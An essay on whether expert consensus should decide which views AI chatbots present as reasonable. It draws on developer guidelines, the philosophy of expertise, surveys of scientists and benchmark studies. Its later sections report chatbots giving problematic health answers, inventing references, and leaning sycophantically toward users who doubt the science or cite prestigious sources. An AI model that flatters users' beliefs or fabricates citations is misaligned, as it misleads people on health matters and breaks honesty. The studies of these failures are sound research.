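# Expert consensus as the test of which views are reasonable in AI answers

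## What the expert-consensus rule says and where AI developers have written it down

Many of the questions people ask AI chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude have disputed answers. When a chatbot answers one, it has to treat some views as reasonable and either omit the others or mention them only as mistakes. The expert-consensus criterion is one rule for deciding which views are reasonable. A view qualifies only if it is compatible with what the relevant experts broadly agree on, or if a real share of those experts hold it. The relevant experts are the community whose agreement settles the claim, such as epidemiologists for a question about what causes a disease, though people often dispute who belongs to that community.

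Suppose someone asks a chatbot, "Do vaccines cause autism?" Epidemiologists have looked for a link in large studies in several countries and found none, and almost nobody who works on the subject believes there is one. Under the rule, the chatbot should simply answer no. The link is a fringe view however many members of the public believe in it, so an answer must either leave it out or say that experts reject it.

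The rule is harder to apply to the question of whether the minimum wage should rise. Economists disagree about how many jobs a given rise would eliminate. Even if they agreed, somebody would still have to weigh higher pay for the workers who keep their jobs against lost work for the ones who don't, and economists have no special standing to make that judgment. A chatbot can use the rule to decide which employment estimates deserve a mention, but the rule offers little help with the rest of the question.

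### The Overton-style answer

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, gave a formal definition of an answer that sets out every reasonable view instead of choosing one. They took the name from the "Overton window", a term in political science for the range of policy ideas that the general public finds acceptable at a given time. For a question x, they define the window as

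W(x) = {y : (x, y) ∈ R}

where y is a possible answer and R is the set of pairs in which y is a reasonable answer to x. A response is Overton-pluralistic if it contains everything in W(x). An Overton-style answer on the minimum wage would therefore include the case for a large rise, the case for a small one, the case for none, and whatever else is in the set.

The difficulty lies in defining R. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant swaths of the population would agree with it. They add that a developer may impose further restrictions, for safety for instance. The two tests can give different results. The evidence test excludes the claim that vaccines cause autism, but the population test includes it wherever enough people believe it. The definition also has a separate category of correct answers, which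 somebody can conclusively verify or an overwhelming majority of people from all backgrounds would accept. But it doesn't remove answers that contradict a correct one from W(x), the set of reasonable answers.

Sorensen and colleagues warn that a badly drawn window of reasonable answers produces false balance, which means presenting a well-supported finding and a view with little support as if they were equally credible. They suggest stating next to each answer how much support or certainty it has, though they note that the language models of the time were poor at this. They also consider letting expert annotators decide what is reasonable, but worry that this would be hard to do at scale.

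*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a later paper, leaves the same gap. It describes the target as a set of viewpoints whose relevance or defensibility someone has "elicited or validated". Eliciting views from the public can produce quite a different set from validating them with specialists.

### Three strengths of the rule

The expert-consensus criterion uses expert opinion instead of public opinion to judge which views are reasonable. It has three versions that differ in strength, and people who argue about it often have different ones in mind.

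The mildest form of the rule only excludes views that almost no expert holds and doesn't specify how to treat the rest. In a more assertive form, the chatbot states the consensus as true, in its own voice, and mentions that some people dissent. In the strictest form, it gives each view space in proportion to its support among experts.

For example, suppose 97 of 100 experts accept a claim and three reject it. An excluding rule with a 5% cut-off would leave out the dissent. The assertive form would have the AI say "this is true, though a few researchers disagree". The proportional form would give the dissenters nine words of a 300-word answer, enough to name their view but not to explain it.

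Suppose experts split 45, 35 and 20 percent between three positions, as they might on a question about wages. Exclusion keeps all three and gives no guidance on their order or length. Under the assertive form, the answer can assert only that the experts are divided, which is worth telling people. The proportional form gives the three positions 135, 105 and 60 words of a 300-word answer.

The proportional form is therefore the most useful on divided questions, but it also requires the most information, because someone has to know what share of experts holds each view. Good surveys of expert opinion exist for only some questions. Without one, a chatbot would presumably rely on how often each view appears in text, where a vocal minority can look like a large one. Exclusion requires only a judgement that a view has almost no support. But if that view turns out to be right, the reader never hears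 of it, whereas the other two forms would at least have mentioned it.

None of the three can completely forbid mentioning fringe views. If a parent asks why some people link vaccines to autism, the answer needs to explain the claim, and it can do so while saying that experts reject it.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has come closest to writing the proportional form down. In the February 2025 edition of the Model Spec, the document that describes its intentions for its models, it told them to favour the positions with the strongest scientific support, and to give competing perspectives attention in proportion to their acceptance and the evidence for them. Acceptance and evidence usually go together, but the instruction gives conflicting guidance when they don't, as with a strong new result that few researchers have taken up yet.

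Expert opinion also appeals to a company for reasons that have little to do with truth. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) lists protecting OpenAI from legal and reputational harm among its goals. An answer that repeats mainstream medical advice is presumably easier to defend in court than one that departs from it, whichever answer is right.

OpenAI has revised the document several times since. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an August 2026 update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. This is relevant to questions like "Why do vaccines cause autism?", which assume a false claim.

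The version now in force dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI reorganised the text around five values, which CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* lists as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that the company cut most of its detailed style guidance but kept objectivity as one of the firmer defaults. Users and developers can explicitly ask for an answer from a particular perspective, but the model should not infer that wish from what it thinks the person wants to hear.

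That restriction targets sycophancy, a model's tendency to shift its answer towards what the user seems to believe. It matters for the expert-consensus rule because a chatbot that states the consensus only to people who already accept it is not really following the rule.

Neither news report mentions a change to the instruction on proportional attention. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi compared the new text with the old and judged them similar in philosophy and in practice. OpenAI acknowledges that its current models do not yet fully reflect the revised document. A later section covers tests of how closely chatbots' answers follow expert opinion.

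OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of more than 1,000 people worldwide on how models should behave. Respondents largely agreed with the Spec, and OpenAI adopted changes based on the points where they disagreed. The public therefore helped shape a rule that directs models towards scientific support, while experts supply the content when the rule applies. This division of labour seems defensible, but the Overton-style definition blurs it.

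### Anthropic's constitution

*Claude's Constitution*, the document Anthropic uses to shape the character of its Claude models, contains guidance both for and against relying on expert consensus.

On political and social topics, Anthropic wants Claude to keep to the facts and to try to represent multiple perspectives where "empirical or moral consensus" is lacking. Read the other way round, this makes consensus a switch: where it exists, Claude has less reason to lay out several views. (Anthropic does not specify whose consensus. For an empirical claim it is presumably that of researchers. For a moral one it is hard to say.)

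Elsewhere Anthropic asks Claude to match its confidence to the strength of the evidence, even where this puts it in tension with "official scientific or government bodies". Anthropic also wants Claude to disagree with experts when it has good reason to, and considers it a breach of honesty to give deliberately vague answers to avoid controversy. Under this guidance, expert consensus is one piece of evidence, which other evidence can outweigh.

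Part of the tension between the two passages goes away because the position of an official body, such as a health agency, can differ from what researchers in the field agree on. A chatbot that departs from the agency may be following the researchers. The passages also cover different things, since one is about how to present a topic and the other about how confident to be. Claude could describe the consensus accurately and add that the evidence behind it looks thinner than the official statement suggests.

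But a model that is allowed to disagree with experts still has to judge in the moment whether its reason is good enough. Anthropic admits that relying on judgement instead of rules makes behaviour somewhat less predictable and harder to evaluate. It also observes that Claude talks with so many people at once that nudging them towards its own views could have an outsized effect on society. A chatbot with an eccentric medical theory could repeat it to everyone who asks, reaching far more people than a doctor with one practice. The case for letting a model overrule experts therefore depends on how often it would be right when it did, and the constitution gives no figure for that.

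### Both sides, and truth-seeking

Meta has described a different aim. In its Llama 4 release, quoted in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the company said its goal was for Llama to "understand and articulate both sides of a contentious issue" and not favour some views over others. The statement does not mention expert support. If public controversy is enough to make an issue contentious, then whether vaccines cause autism is a contentious issue, and an answer that gave both sides equal standing would be a clear case of false balance. On the minimum wage, the same aim is fairly harmless, although "both sides" reduces a range of positions to two.

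A US executive order of July 2025 requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be "truth-seeking." Truth is a different standard from expert agreement, but an official who applies the order to a disputed question still has to decide whose reading of the evidence to trust.

### OvertonBench: coverage of the public's views

Sorensen later worked with Poole-Dayan and colleagues on OvertonBench, a benchmark for measuring Overton-style answers. Its Overton window is based on the public's views, without input from experts.

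The benchmark uses 60 questions and responses from 1,208 people in the United States, matched to the population by age, gender, ethnicity and political party. Each participant answered three questions. For each one, they wrote a short statement of their own view, rated from 1 to 5 how well the answers of eight language models represented that view, and then voted on at least ten statements by other participants. An algorithm grouped people who voted alike, and each group counted as one viewpoint. A model's answer covers a viewpoint if that group's average rating of the answer is at least 4. The model's score for a question is the share of viewpoints its answer covers, and the benchmark averages these scores over all questions.

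One question, about gun control, produced six viewpoints. An answer that represents only the call for stricter laws, held by about 61% of participants, and a mixed position, held by about 5%, scores 2/6, or 0.33. A second version of the score weights each viewpoint by its number of holders and gives the same answer about 0.66.

The models averaged between 0.35 and 0.41, with DeepSeek V3 at the top. Covering exactly one viewpoint per question would have earned 0.169, which implies roughly six viewpoints on a typical question, so the models were covering a little over two of them. Pooling the best answers of all eight models raised the score only to 0.687. On the weighted version, an imaginary model that covered just the largest group every time would have scored 0.524, and every model except DeepSeek V3 fell short of that. (These were models of early 2025. OpenAI removed two of them, GPT-4.1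 and o4-mini, from ChatGPT in February 2026.)

Low OvertonBench scores show that chatbots omit some groups' views, but those views may not all be reasonable, and the benchmark has no step that checks. Sorensen and colleagues had suggested filtering the survey results afterwards, by a further poll or by some top-down test. OvertonBench instead counts every group it finds. Poole-Dayan and colleagues limit the problem by choosing questions about values and avoiding questions of factual recall. The benchmark therefore mostly covers topics like the minimum wage, where expert agreement is least useful as a test.

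The separation isn't complete, though. Climate policy is one of the topics, and a person can oppose limits on carbon emissions because of the cost or because they think the climate isn't warming. If people who reject the warming formed a group, a model could lose points for following the expert-consensus rule.

Broad coverage also differs from perceived neutrality. Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared their scores with an earlier study of political slant and found that models with wider coverage tended to seem more slanted (a correlation of −0.41). The comparison included only seven models, so this could easily be chance. A link is still plausible because a bland centrist answer can strike most readers as fair while representing hardly anyone's actual view.

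### Five questions for each case

The expert-consensus rule looks obviously right on vaccines and of limited use on the minimum wage, but two examples aren't enough to show where it starts to fail. Later sections apply the same five questions to each of several cases from science, medicine, law, broadcasting, economics and AI.

1. Who counted as the experts? Labour economists, economists in general and people who study poverty might give three different pictures of the minimum wage.
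2. How did anyone establish that they agreed? A survey of researchers, a count of published papers, a committee's vote and an agency's press release are evidence of very different quality.
3. Was the claim one of fact or of value? Many questions mix the two, and then it matters which part the experts agreed on.
4. Did the experts have a stake in the answer? Money is the obvious kind, but a career built on a theory is a stake too.
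5. Would the rule have given a good answer? This has to take in both what people could have known at the time and what they learned later. A rule can give a false answer in a case where nobody had a better one to offer.

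## Why agreement among experts is evidence, and when it is not

Nobody can check more than a small share of what they believe. Someone who wonders whether statins prevent heart attacks can't run a trial, and most people who looked up the published trials couldn't judge the statistics. So they have to decide whom to trust. The expert-consensus rule settles that question for chatbot users in advance, so the case for it depends on whether agreement among experts is a good guide to the truth.

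### Five clues for a layperson

The philosopher Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice could be justified in believing one expert over another when the two contradict each other. He listed five kinds of evidence:

- the arguments each expert gives, and how well each answers the other's
- whether further experts agree with one of them
- how other experts rate their competence, including through degrees and licences
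- their interests and biases
- their track records

A novice can rarely tell whether an expert's premises are true, but can notice when one expert answers every objection and another leaves several unanswered. Goldman accepts this as a weak sign of expertise, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are. Polished answers are presumably an even weaker sign of expertise in chatbots, which write fluently about subjects they get wrong.

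Experts' interests are easier to find out about. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of those funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. A bias that a whole field shares is much harder to spot, because everyone the novice might consult has it.

Goldman thinks experts' track records may be the best evidence, but novices can seldom get them. On most questions, it is much easier to find out whether experts agree.

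### Condorcet's calculation

In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet gave the classic argument for trusting agreement. His jury theorem applies to a group answering a yes-or-no question. If each member is more likely than not to be right and decides independently, the majority is more likely to be right than any single member. The majority's chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows.

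Take 101 experts who are each right 60% of the time. The chance that at least 51 of them are right is

Σ (k = 51 to 101) C(101, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(101−k) ≈ 0.98

where C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose k experts out of 101. So a crowd of mediocre experts is right about 98% of the time.

Now suppose the same 101 experts belong to five schools of thought of roughly equal size, and every member simply repeats what the school's founder believes. The majority is right only when at least three of the five founders are, and the chance of that is

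10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68

Independence matters more than head count, because adding a thousand disciples in the same proportions would leave this figure at 68%, while adding two more independent schools of similar size would raise it to 71%. If one school has 51 or more members, its founder alone decides the vote and the figure drops to 60%.

Condorcet's theorem also works in reverse. If a misleading method makes each expert right only 40% of the time, a majority of 101 independent experts is wrong about 98% of the time. If each expert is right 51% of the time, the majority is right only about 58% of the time. In *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, Mizrahi asks why anyone should assume that an expert's judgement is evidence at all. The theorem can't be used to answer this question, because it assumes how accurate the experts are.

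The 98% figure also applies only before the votes are counted. After that, the probability that the majority is right depends heavily on the margin. For someone who started out undecided, a 51–50 split among independent experts makes the majority's answer only 60% likely, because 50 votes on each side cancel out and leave one expert's opinion. A 61–40 split makes it more than 99.9% likely. A bare majority is therefore weak evidence, even among many experts.

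### What a second opinion adds

Goldman reached a similar conclusion by asking how much a second expert's agreement should change a novice's mind. Call the claim H and the experts X and Y. Learning that X believes H should multiply the novice's odds on H by

P(X believes H, if H is true) / P(X believes H, if H is false)

For an expert who is right 60% of the time either way, this is 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, which moves a novice from 50% to 60%. Learning that Y agrees multiplies the odds again, by

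P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is true) / P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is false)

If Y is equally accurate and reached the view independently, Y's agreement multiplies the odds by another 1.5, and the novice should raise their confidence to 69%. If Y believes whatever X believes, Y is certain to agree whether X is right or wrong, so the novice's confidence should not change.

The same is true of less slavish followers. Suppose Y adopts 80% of X's opinions, but is just as likely to adopt the false ones as the true ones. The ratio is 0.8/0.8, so Y's agreement adds nothing. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector. Y's agreement counts as evidence only if Y is more likely to adopt X's true opinions than the false ones.

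Even in a field where everybody reads everybody else, experts can supply plenty of independent evidence, provided they check what they read. For example, one expert can listen to another's reasons, think of objections the other missed, find that those objections fail, and then agree.

A small group can therefore outweigh a large one. Forty disciples of one teacher together multiply the odds in favor of their view by 1.5, while three independent experts who disagree with them multiply the odds in favor of the opposing view by about 3.4. Goldman gives the example of creationism. Assuming that creationists depend more heavily on their opinion leaders than evolutionary scientists do, he would not expect a novice to side with the creationists even if they were the larger group.

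Novices usually can't see how each expert reached a view. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that novices should presume the experts reached their views independently until there is evidence otherwise. Goldman disagreed, because people who work in the same field are so often influenced by the same third person. That seems right, so someone who relies on a consensus ought to have some grounds for thinking its members checked each other's work.

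### Proposed tests

Miller (2024), in *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge*, discusses when a scientific consensus amounts to knowledge, a question he had proposed an answer to in 2013. Researchers can agree because they share a bias or a common enemy, so their agreement is good evidence only if knowledge is the best explanation for it. He thinks it is when three conditions all hold. First, the researchers share standards of evidence and basic concepts, so that they are agreeing about the same claim. Second, several kinds of evidence appear to support that claim. Third, the community is socially diverse, which makes a shared prejudice a less likely explanation.

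The condition about evidence applies Condorcet's point to methods as well as people. If laboratory experiments, patient records and randomised trials all support the same conclusion, a flaw peculiar to one of them can't explain the agreement. But a layperson would struggle to tell whether the methods are independent or all rely on the same faulty measurement.

In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, Anderson proposes criteria that ordinary citizens can use. They can check whether a speaker does research in the relevant field, whether the speaker has a conflict of interest or a history of misleading people, and whether the speaker answers criticism or just repeats refuted claims. They can then check whether the people who meet these criteria agree. Anderson tried the criteria on global warming and found that anyone with an ordinary education and access to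 the Web could easily apply them.

She also notes that surveys show a gap between scientific and public opinion on global warming. Many people either don't apply such criteria or apply them badly, and a chatbot that did the checking for them could help. But the criteria are easier to apply to global warming than to questions where both sides include well-qualified researchers who publish in good journals and answer their critics.

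In *Why Trust Science?* (2019), the historian of science Naomi Oreskes put more weight on what happens within the community. She argued that scientific claims earn trust by surviving scrutiny from colleagues, and that a diverse community scrutinizes claims better because its members notice different assumptions. These colleagues resemble Goldman's expert who agrees after looking for objections. But an outsider may struggle to tell whether a lack of open criticism means that a claim has withstood all objections or that people are afraid to object.

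Peter Vickers, a philosopher of science at Durham University, argued in his 2022 book *Identifying Future-Proof Science* that a claim is very unlikely to be overturned once about 95% of a large and diverse scientific community regards it as established fact. The section on peptic ulcers and continental drift covers whether past reversals ever met that threshold. A numerical threshold would suit AI developers because they could write it into their instructions, but they would then need a way to measure agreement.

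### Polling the scientists

Times Higher Education's *‘Institute for scientific facts’ aims to smash fake news* describes Vickers's original plan for an institute that would email as many as 100,000 scientists at a time about contested questions. Researchers can also estimate agreement by counting published papers, but polling lets them ask about one exact statement and find out what scientists think now.

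Vickers, Adamo and colleagues describe a June 2023 trial of their survey method in *Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion*. They recruited a colleague at each of 30 institutions in 12 countries to email the scientists there, expecting that people would be more likely to answer someone from their own university. The email linked to a survey that took about ten seconds, with one statement and five options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Of the 20,085 scientists invited, 6,807 (33.9%) answered, compared with 7% to 25% in similar surveys they cite.

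The statement "Science has put it beyond reasonable doubt that COVID-19 is caused by ..." was chosen to see what a solid consensus looks like when measured this way, and 93.2% agreed with it.

That is below 95%, for a claim about as secure as any in medicine. The wording explains some of the shortfall. At CONICET, Argentina's main public research body, only 78% agreed. When the team later asked scientists there whether scientific evidence shows that a virus causes COVID-19, leaving out "beyond reasonable doubt", more than 99% of the 143 who replied agreed. Later respondents to the original survey also agreed less often. Agreement stood at 95.2% halfway through, and the later replies must have averaged about 89% to bring it down to the final figure. If reluctant respondents agree less, the two-thirds who never answered might agree less still.

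Vickers and colleagues conclude that a fixed score means little. They would compare each new result with the COVID-19 baseline from the same method, so 93% on a similarly worded question about climate change would count as a solid consensus. This is sensible, but it makes the 95% threshold hard to use as a cut-off, because rephrasing the question could move a result above or below it.

A later poll about alien life shows how much the level of agreement can depend on how neutral answers are counted. According to Durham University's *Do aliens exist?*, 86.6% of 521 astrobiologists agreed in 2024 that at least basic life probably exists somewhere beyond Earth, about 12% were neutral, and fewer than 2% disagreed. Leaving out the neutral answers raises agreement to about 98%. A chatbot may fairly report that most astrobiologists think alien life is likely, but it would be wrong to treat the 98%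 as a sign that the question is settled, since nobody has ever found any such life.

Polls like these also don't measure whether scientists reached their views independently. Among physicists, 93.5% endorsed the COVID-19 statement, about the same as everyone else. Vickers and colleagues take this as evidence that a scientist's field matters little on such a well-known question, and they defend broad samples as protection against echo chambers. But few physicists have examined the virus themselves. Most are presumably repeating what virologists found, so on Goldman's analysis their votes add very little evidence.

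The polls are most useful for correcting an impression left by the news. In April 2025, researchers reported that the distant planet K2-18b might have traces of a gas that living things produce on Earth, and the press treated this as a major advance. Vickers's team polled astrobiologists within days. ScienceAlert's *We Surveyed Scientists About Aliens. Their Answers Were Revealing* reports that only 6.6% agreed that scientists had probably found alien life there, while nearly two-thirds disagreed. A chatbot relying only on the headlines could easily have got this wrong.

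A percentage also puts lists of dissenters in proportion. The Discovery Institute, an American organisation that opposes the theory of evolution, has collected more than 1,000 signatures from scientists who doubt it, including surgeons and civil engineers. Vickers and colleagues estimate that at least 10 million people worldwide are scientists in this loose sense, so 1,000 dissenters are compatible with 99.99% agreement. They add that 500 dissenters might matter more if they all specialised in the subject.

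### Does the rule silence useful dissent?

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill gave the best-known argument against shutting out minority views. He argued that a rejected opinion may be true or partly true. Even if it is wholly false, people who never hear the accepted view challenged will forget the reasons for it and hold it as a prejudice. But Mill also thought the number of doctrines that nobody seriously disputes would grow as knowledge improved.

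One reply is that dissent is useful among people who can test it. If a chatbot tells a parent that vaccines don't cause autism, epidemiologists can still argue about it in their journals. I find this persuasive for vaccines, because researchers have tested the dissenting claim many times. It is less persuasive when the dissenters have an argument that nobody has answered, especially since the person asking may be a student who will later work on the problem.

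Kristen Intemann, a philosopher of science, objected in 2017 to how much effort goes into proving consensus on climate change. She warned that arguing over the exact level of agreement suggests that governments must wait for consensus before they act. Governments can have good reason to act without it. If 70% of toxicologists think a chemical in drinking water causes cancer, a city has good reason to restrict it, even if the other 30% disagree. Intemann's warning also applies to how chatbots phrase their answers, because users can take "experts disagree" to mean that there is no reason to do anything yet.

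The philosopher John Beatty studied a group of scientists who had to advise on acceptable doses of radiation, and described how their concern for their credibility conflicted with reporting their disagreements accurately. He and Alfred Moore later argued that a committee can be more trustworthy when it acknowledges its dissenters, because outsiders can then see that it heard the objections. A unanimous report may therefore be weaker evidence than one with a published minority opinion.

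These arguments count against requiring agreement before acting, and against taking a committee's joint statement as a measure of what its members believe. Neither shows that agreement is worthless as evidence.

### Experts certify experts

Critics also argue that the rule is circular. People are supposed to believe what the experts agree on, but other experts decide who counts as an expert. A college of homeopaths could license only people who believe in homeopathy and then report unanimous agreement that it works.

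Goldman's solution is for novices to judge experts by their track records. Anybody can later check many of the claims that only an expert can make today. His example is a solar eclipse predicted for Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. Hardly anyone can work out now whether the prediction is right, but on the day people in Santa Fe will be able to see for themselves. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right must know something that others don't, and a novice can recognise this without learning any astronomy. Once a few experts have proved themselves, novices can reasonably give some trust to the people those experts train and vouch for.

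Homeopaths fail this test because their patients do no better in careful trials than patients who take a placebo. The test helps much less with the minimum wage. Nobody can observe what employment would have been without a given increase, so economists can dispute each other's records indefinitely.

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a more recent critique of Goldman's approach, casts doubt on whether it reliably leaves novices with better-justified judgements. The criticism may well hold for a juror, who has no time to investigate the witnesses. An AI developer has more time and money, and could at least check which fields have a record of successful predictions before telling a model to defer to them.

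### One assistant, hundreds of millions of users

All these arguments assume that people get their information from many sources. Suppose patients ask different doctors, each of whom is right about 90% of the time. On any one question, some patients hear the wrong answer, but others hear the right one, and they can compare answers. If everybody asks one assistant that is also right 90% of the time, the average number of wrong answers is the same. But on any one question, nearly everyone gets the right answer or nearly everyone gets the wrong one, and a user who asks a friend for a second opinion may hear the assistant's answer again.

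Experts use AI assistants too. If 101 researchers consult the same one before forming their views, their opinions could come to resemble those of a few schools of thought, and the chance that their majority is right would fall from 98% towards 68% or lower. A later poll might find stronger agreement, but it would be weaker evidence. Using models from several companies would help only somewhat, since developers train them on much of the same text.

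Scale also increases the benefits. Many people wrongly believe that scientists are divided on questions they settled long ago, and an assistant with hundreds of millions of users could correct that misconception faster than any information campaign.

The risk is greatest if the assistant leaves minority views out altogether. It can state the consensus and the dissenters' best reason in a sentence or two. That reason is worth including when specialists still hold the minority view and their colleagues have not yet answered their argument. On vaccines and autism, including it would mostly give a discredited claim a larger audience.

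## Do chatbots' answers follow expert consensus?

More than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness, according to an OpenAI figure in *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026). The model's answers can differ from what OpenAI has written in its Model Spec. Researchers have mostly tested chatbots on settled science, by asking about a claim that experts accept or reject and checking whether the answer agrees with them. The results vary a great deal with how researchers ask and what else they put in the prompt.

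### Health questions

Chatbots handle familiar vaccine myths well. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Address Common Vaccination Myths and Misconceptions* tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 on eleven myths, asking about each in two ways, one of them in the voice of a convinced believer. All three models rejected the myths every time, and medical experts rated the answers as accurate. But the answers were hard to read, and harder still when the user sounded like a believer. Claude Sonnet 4 scored below 30 on the Flesch Reading Ease scale, which runs from roughly 0 to 100 and gives lower scores to text with long words and sentences. Text at that level suits academics, so a worried parent might well stop reading before reaching the main point.

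Nicholas Tiller of Harbor-UCLA Medical Center and colleagues reported much worse results in *BMJ Open* in April 2026. In February 2025, they had asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek 50 questions each, with ten each on cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Two experts in each field rated the answers. According to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*, they found 49.6% of the 250 answers problematic, 30% somewhat and 19.6% highly.

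BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* defines a problematic answer as one that could plausibly lead a lay person to ineffective treatment or harm if followed without professional guidance. The raters also considered false balance. The 49.6% figure therefore includes answers that contradict the consensus, but presumably also answers that get the science right and omit an important warning.

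Tiller and colleagues chose subjects that attract misinformation and wrote the prompts to push the chatbots towards bad advice, so the figure is not an everyday error rate either. They accept that these choices may have inflated the result. The form of the question also mattered. Of the 49 highly problematic answers, 40 came from open-ended prompts, which typically asked for a list. A chatbot asked for ten supplements that build muscle may name ten, even if only two or three have good evidence behind them.

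Studies with more ordinary questions have found lower rates. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* reports that four chatbots, asked about a wrist injury, made an inaccurate or misleading statement in 8 of 44 answers (18%). Copilot and Gemini 3.5 Flash gave four of these answers each, while ChatGPT 5.5 and Perplexity gave none. None of the 44 contained potentially harmful advice. An earlier study by Draelos and colleagues used patients' requests for medical advice. According to *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information*, that study found rates of problematic answers from 21.6% for Claude to 43.2% for Llama, and rates of unsafe answers from 5% to 13%.

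These studies define a bad answer differently and cover different models, so the difference between 49.6% and 18% does not establish a trend. But they suggest that a chatbot's reliability depends heavily on the subject. In Tiller's study, the chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer and worst on nutrition and athletic performance.

Readers will often struggle to check an answer against the research. Tiller and colleagues also asked the chatbots for references, and none produced a fully accurate list. Newer models still invent references. In the rosacea study, the share of fabricated references ranged across question sets from 18% to 50% for ChatGPT-5.2 and from 10% to 58% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 70% of the questions.

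### When the user doubts the science

People often state an opinion when they ask about science, as in "I think climate change is overblown, but is it real?" A sycophantic model would soften its answer to suit this user and move towards false balance. Cheon (2026), in *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, tested whether this happens with three open models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. These models have seven or eight billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial systems. Cheon chose open models to examine their internal workings as well as their answers.

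The questions covered climate change, vaccine safety and evolution. Some asked about an established fact, such as whether human activity is the main cause of warming since 1950. In others, the user asserted a common myth and the model had to correct it. Cheon wrote each item in five wordings and varied the user's attitude, which was neutral, concerned, mildly sceptical or strongly sceptical. This produced 135,000 single-turn responses.

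A judge scored each response from 0 to 3 on fidelity to the consensus and on false balance. The scores hardly changed with the user's attitude, with fidelity staying near the top of the scale and false balance near the bottom. To detect smaller changes, Cheon then measured how often the responses used wording that asserts the consensus, wording that hedges, and wording that treats two sides as comparable.

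On climate, Llama's rate of consensus-asserting language roughly tripled as the user became more sceptical, from 0.066 to 0.185, while hedging and false balance stayed flat. A user who was concerned but not sceptical had almost no effect, so Llama was responding to the doubt. Qwen's rate rose by 0.054, in a softer tone, and Mistral's rate hardly changed.

The threefold change is smaller than it sounds because the rate started so low. When a separate judge compared Llama's answers to neutral and strongly sceptical users, it picked the answer given to the sceptic as more assertive in 63.6% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. Both answers state the consensus, and they differ modestly in emphasis.

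To find out why Mistral held steady, Cheon trained simple classifiers to tell from a model's internal activity whether the user was neutral or strongly sceptical. The best classifiers were right every time for Llama and Qwen, but only 72% of the time for Mistral. Cheon's explanation is that Mistral held steady by accident, because it barely registered the scepticism. It did start to react in longer conversations. Cheon also altered Llama's internal activity to see whether its answers would change, but this experiment was too weak to establish cause and effect.

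For Llama, the reassuring result on climate did not carry over to vaccines. When a user asserted a vaccine myth and sounded strongly sceptical, Llama's consensus-asserting language fell by 0.050, whereas it rose by 0.133 for climate myths. Qwen behaved much the same on both subjects, so the problem is specific to Llama's answers on vaccines. The drop is small but worrying, because a parent who doubts vaccines is the person who most needs a firm answer. A developer who tested Llama only on climate would have missed it.

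Cheon also tested longer conversations, using five-turn exchanges about climate in which the user grew steadily more sceptical and ended with conspiracy theories. Llama's average assertiveness barely fell, from 2.63 to 2.54. But it stated basic facts less firmly (down 0.38) and rebutted myths more firmly (up 0.50). These changes largely cancelled out, so a developer who looked only at the average would have missed them. Cheon used only a modest number of items in this test and doesn't treat the sizes of the changes as precise.

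*Validation Bias in Large Language Model Responses to Cancer Treatment Queries* (Johnson et al., 2026) found more of the sycophancy that Cheon was looking for. When users framed their questions in ways that went against the evidence, unsafe answers became more common for both alternative and evidence-based treatments, though the increase was statistically significant only for alternative ones. A single language model judged the answers, and the user's side of the conversation followed a fixed script. The results may differ from Cheon's because a patient who has settled on a treatment wants support as well as facts, and a model trained to be supportive may give too much support.

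### When an expert disagrees

A user can also cite someone else, and *Confident but Conflicted* (Qi and Lerman, 2026) tested how far this changes a model's view, using twelve health claims. Four were plainly false, such as the claim that 5G signals break the bonds in human DNA. Four exaggerated a real effect, and four were defensible but too absolute. Each model rated its agreement with a claim on a seven-point scale and wrote a counter-claim to its own view. It then read that counter-claim, now credited to an outside source, and gave a new rating.

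The source ranged from an anonymous Reddit user (authority 1) to the World Health Organization (authority 4). The supporting evidence ranged from a pilot study of 24 people (evidence 1) to a replicated trial of 8,200 (evidence 4). Qi and Lerman scored each attempt as

(steps moved towards the counter-claim) / (authority × evidence)

and called the result trust elasticity. On the false claims, the average was close to zero for all four models, from 0.02 for Qwen3.5-9B to 0.26 for Llama-3.3-70B. The models gave more ground on the exaggerated and absolute claims, which seems right, because those claims had room for correction.

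The formula makes the result on false claims look somewhat safer than it is. A one-step move scores 1 if it follows a Reddit user's pilot study, but only 1/16 if it follows a large trial by the World Health Organization. Even a swing across the whole scale would score only 0.375 in the second case. The average can therefore be near zero even if models shift their answers in response to prestigious sources. Qi and Lerman report mild shifts in Grok-3 and Llama on genetically modified food and 5G when the source was prestigious, though neither model reversed its position.

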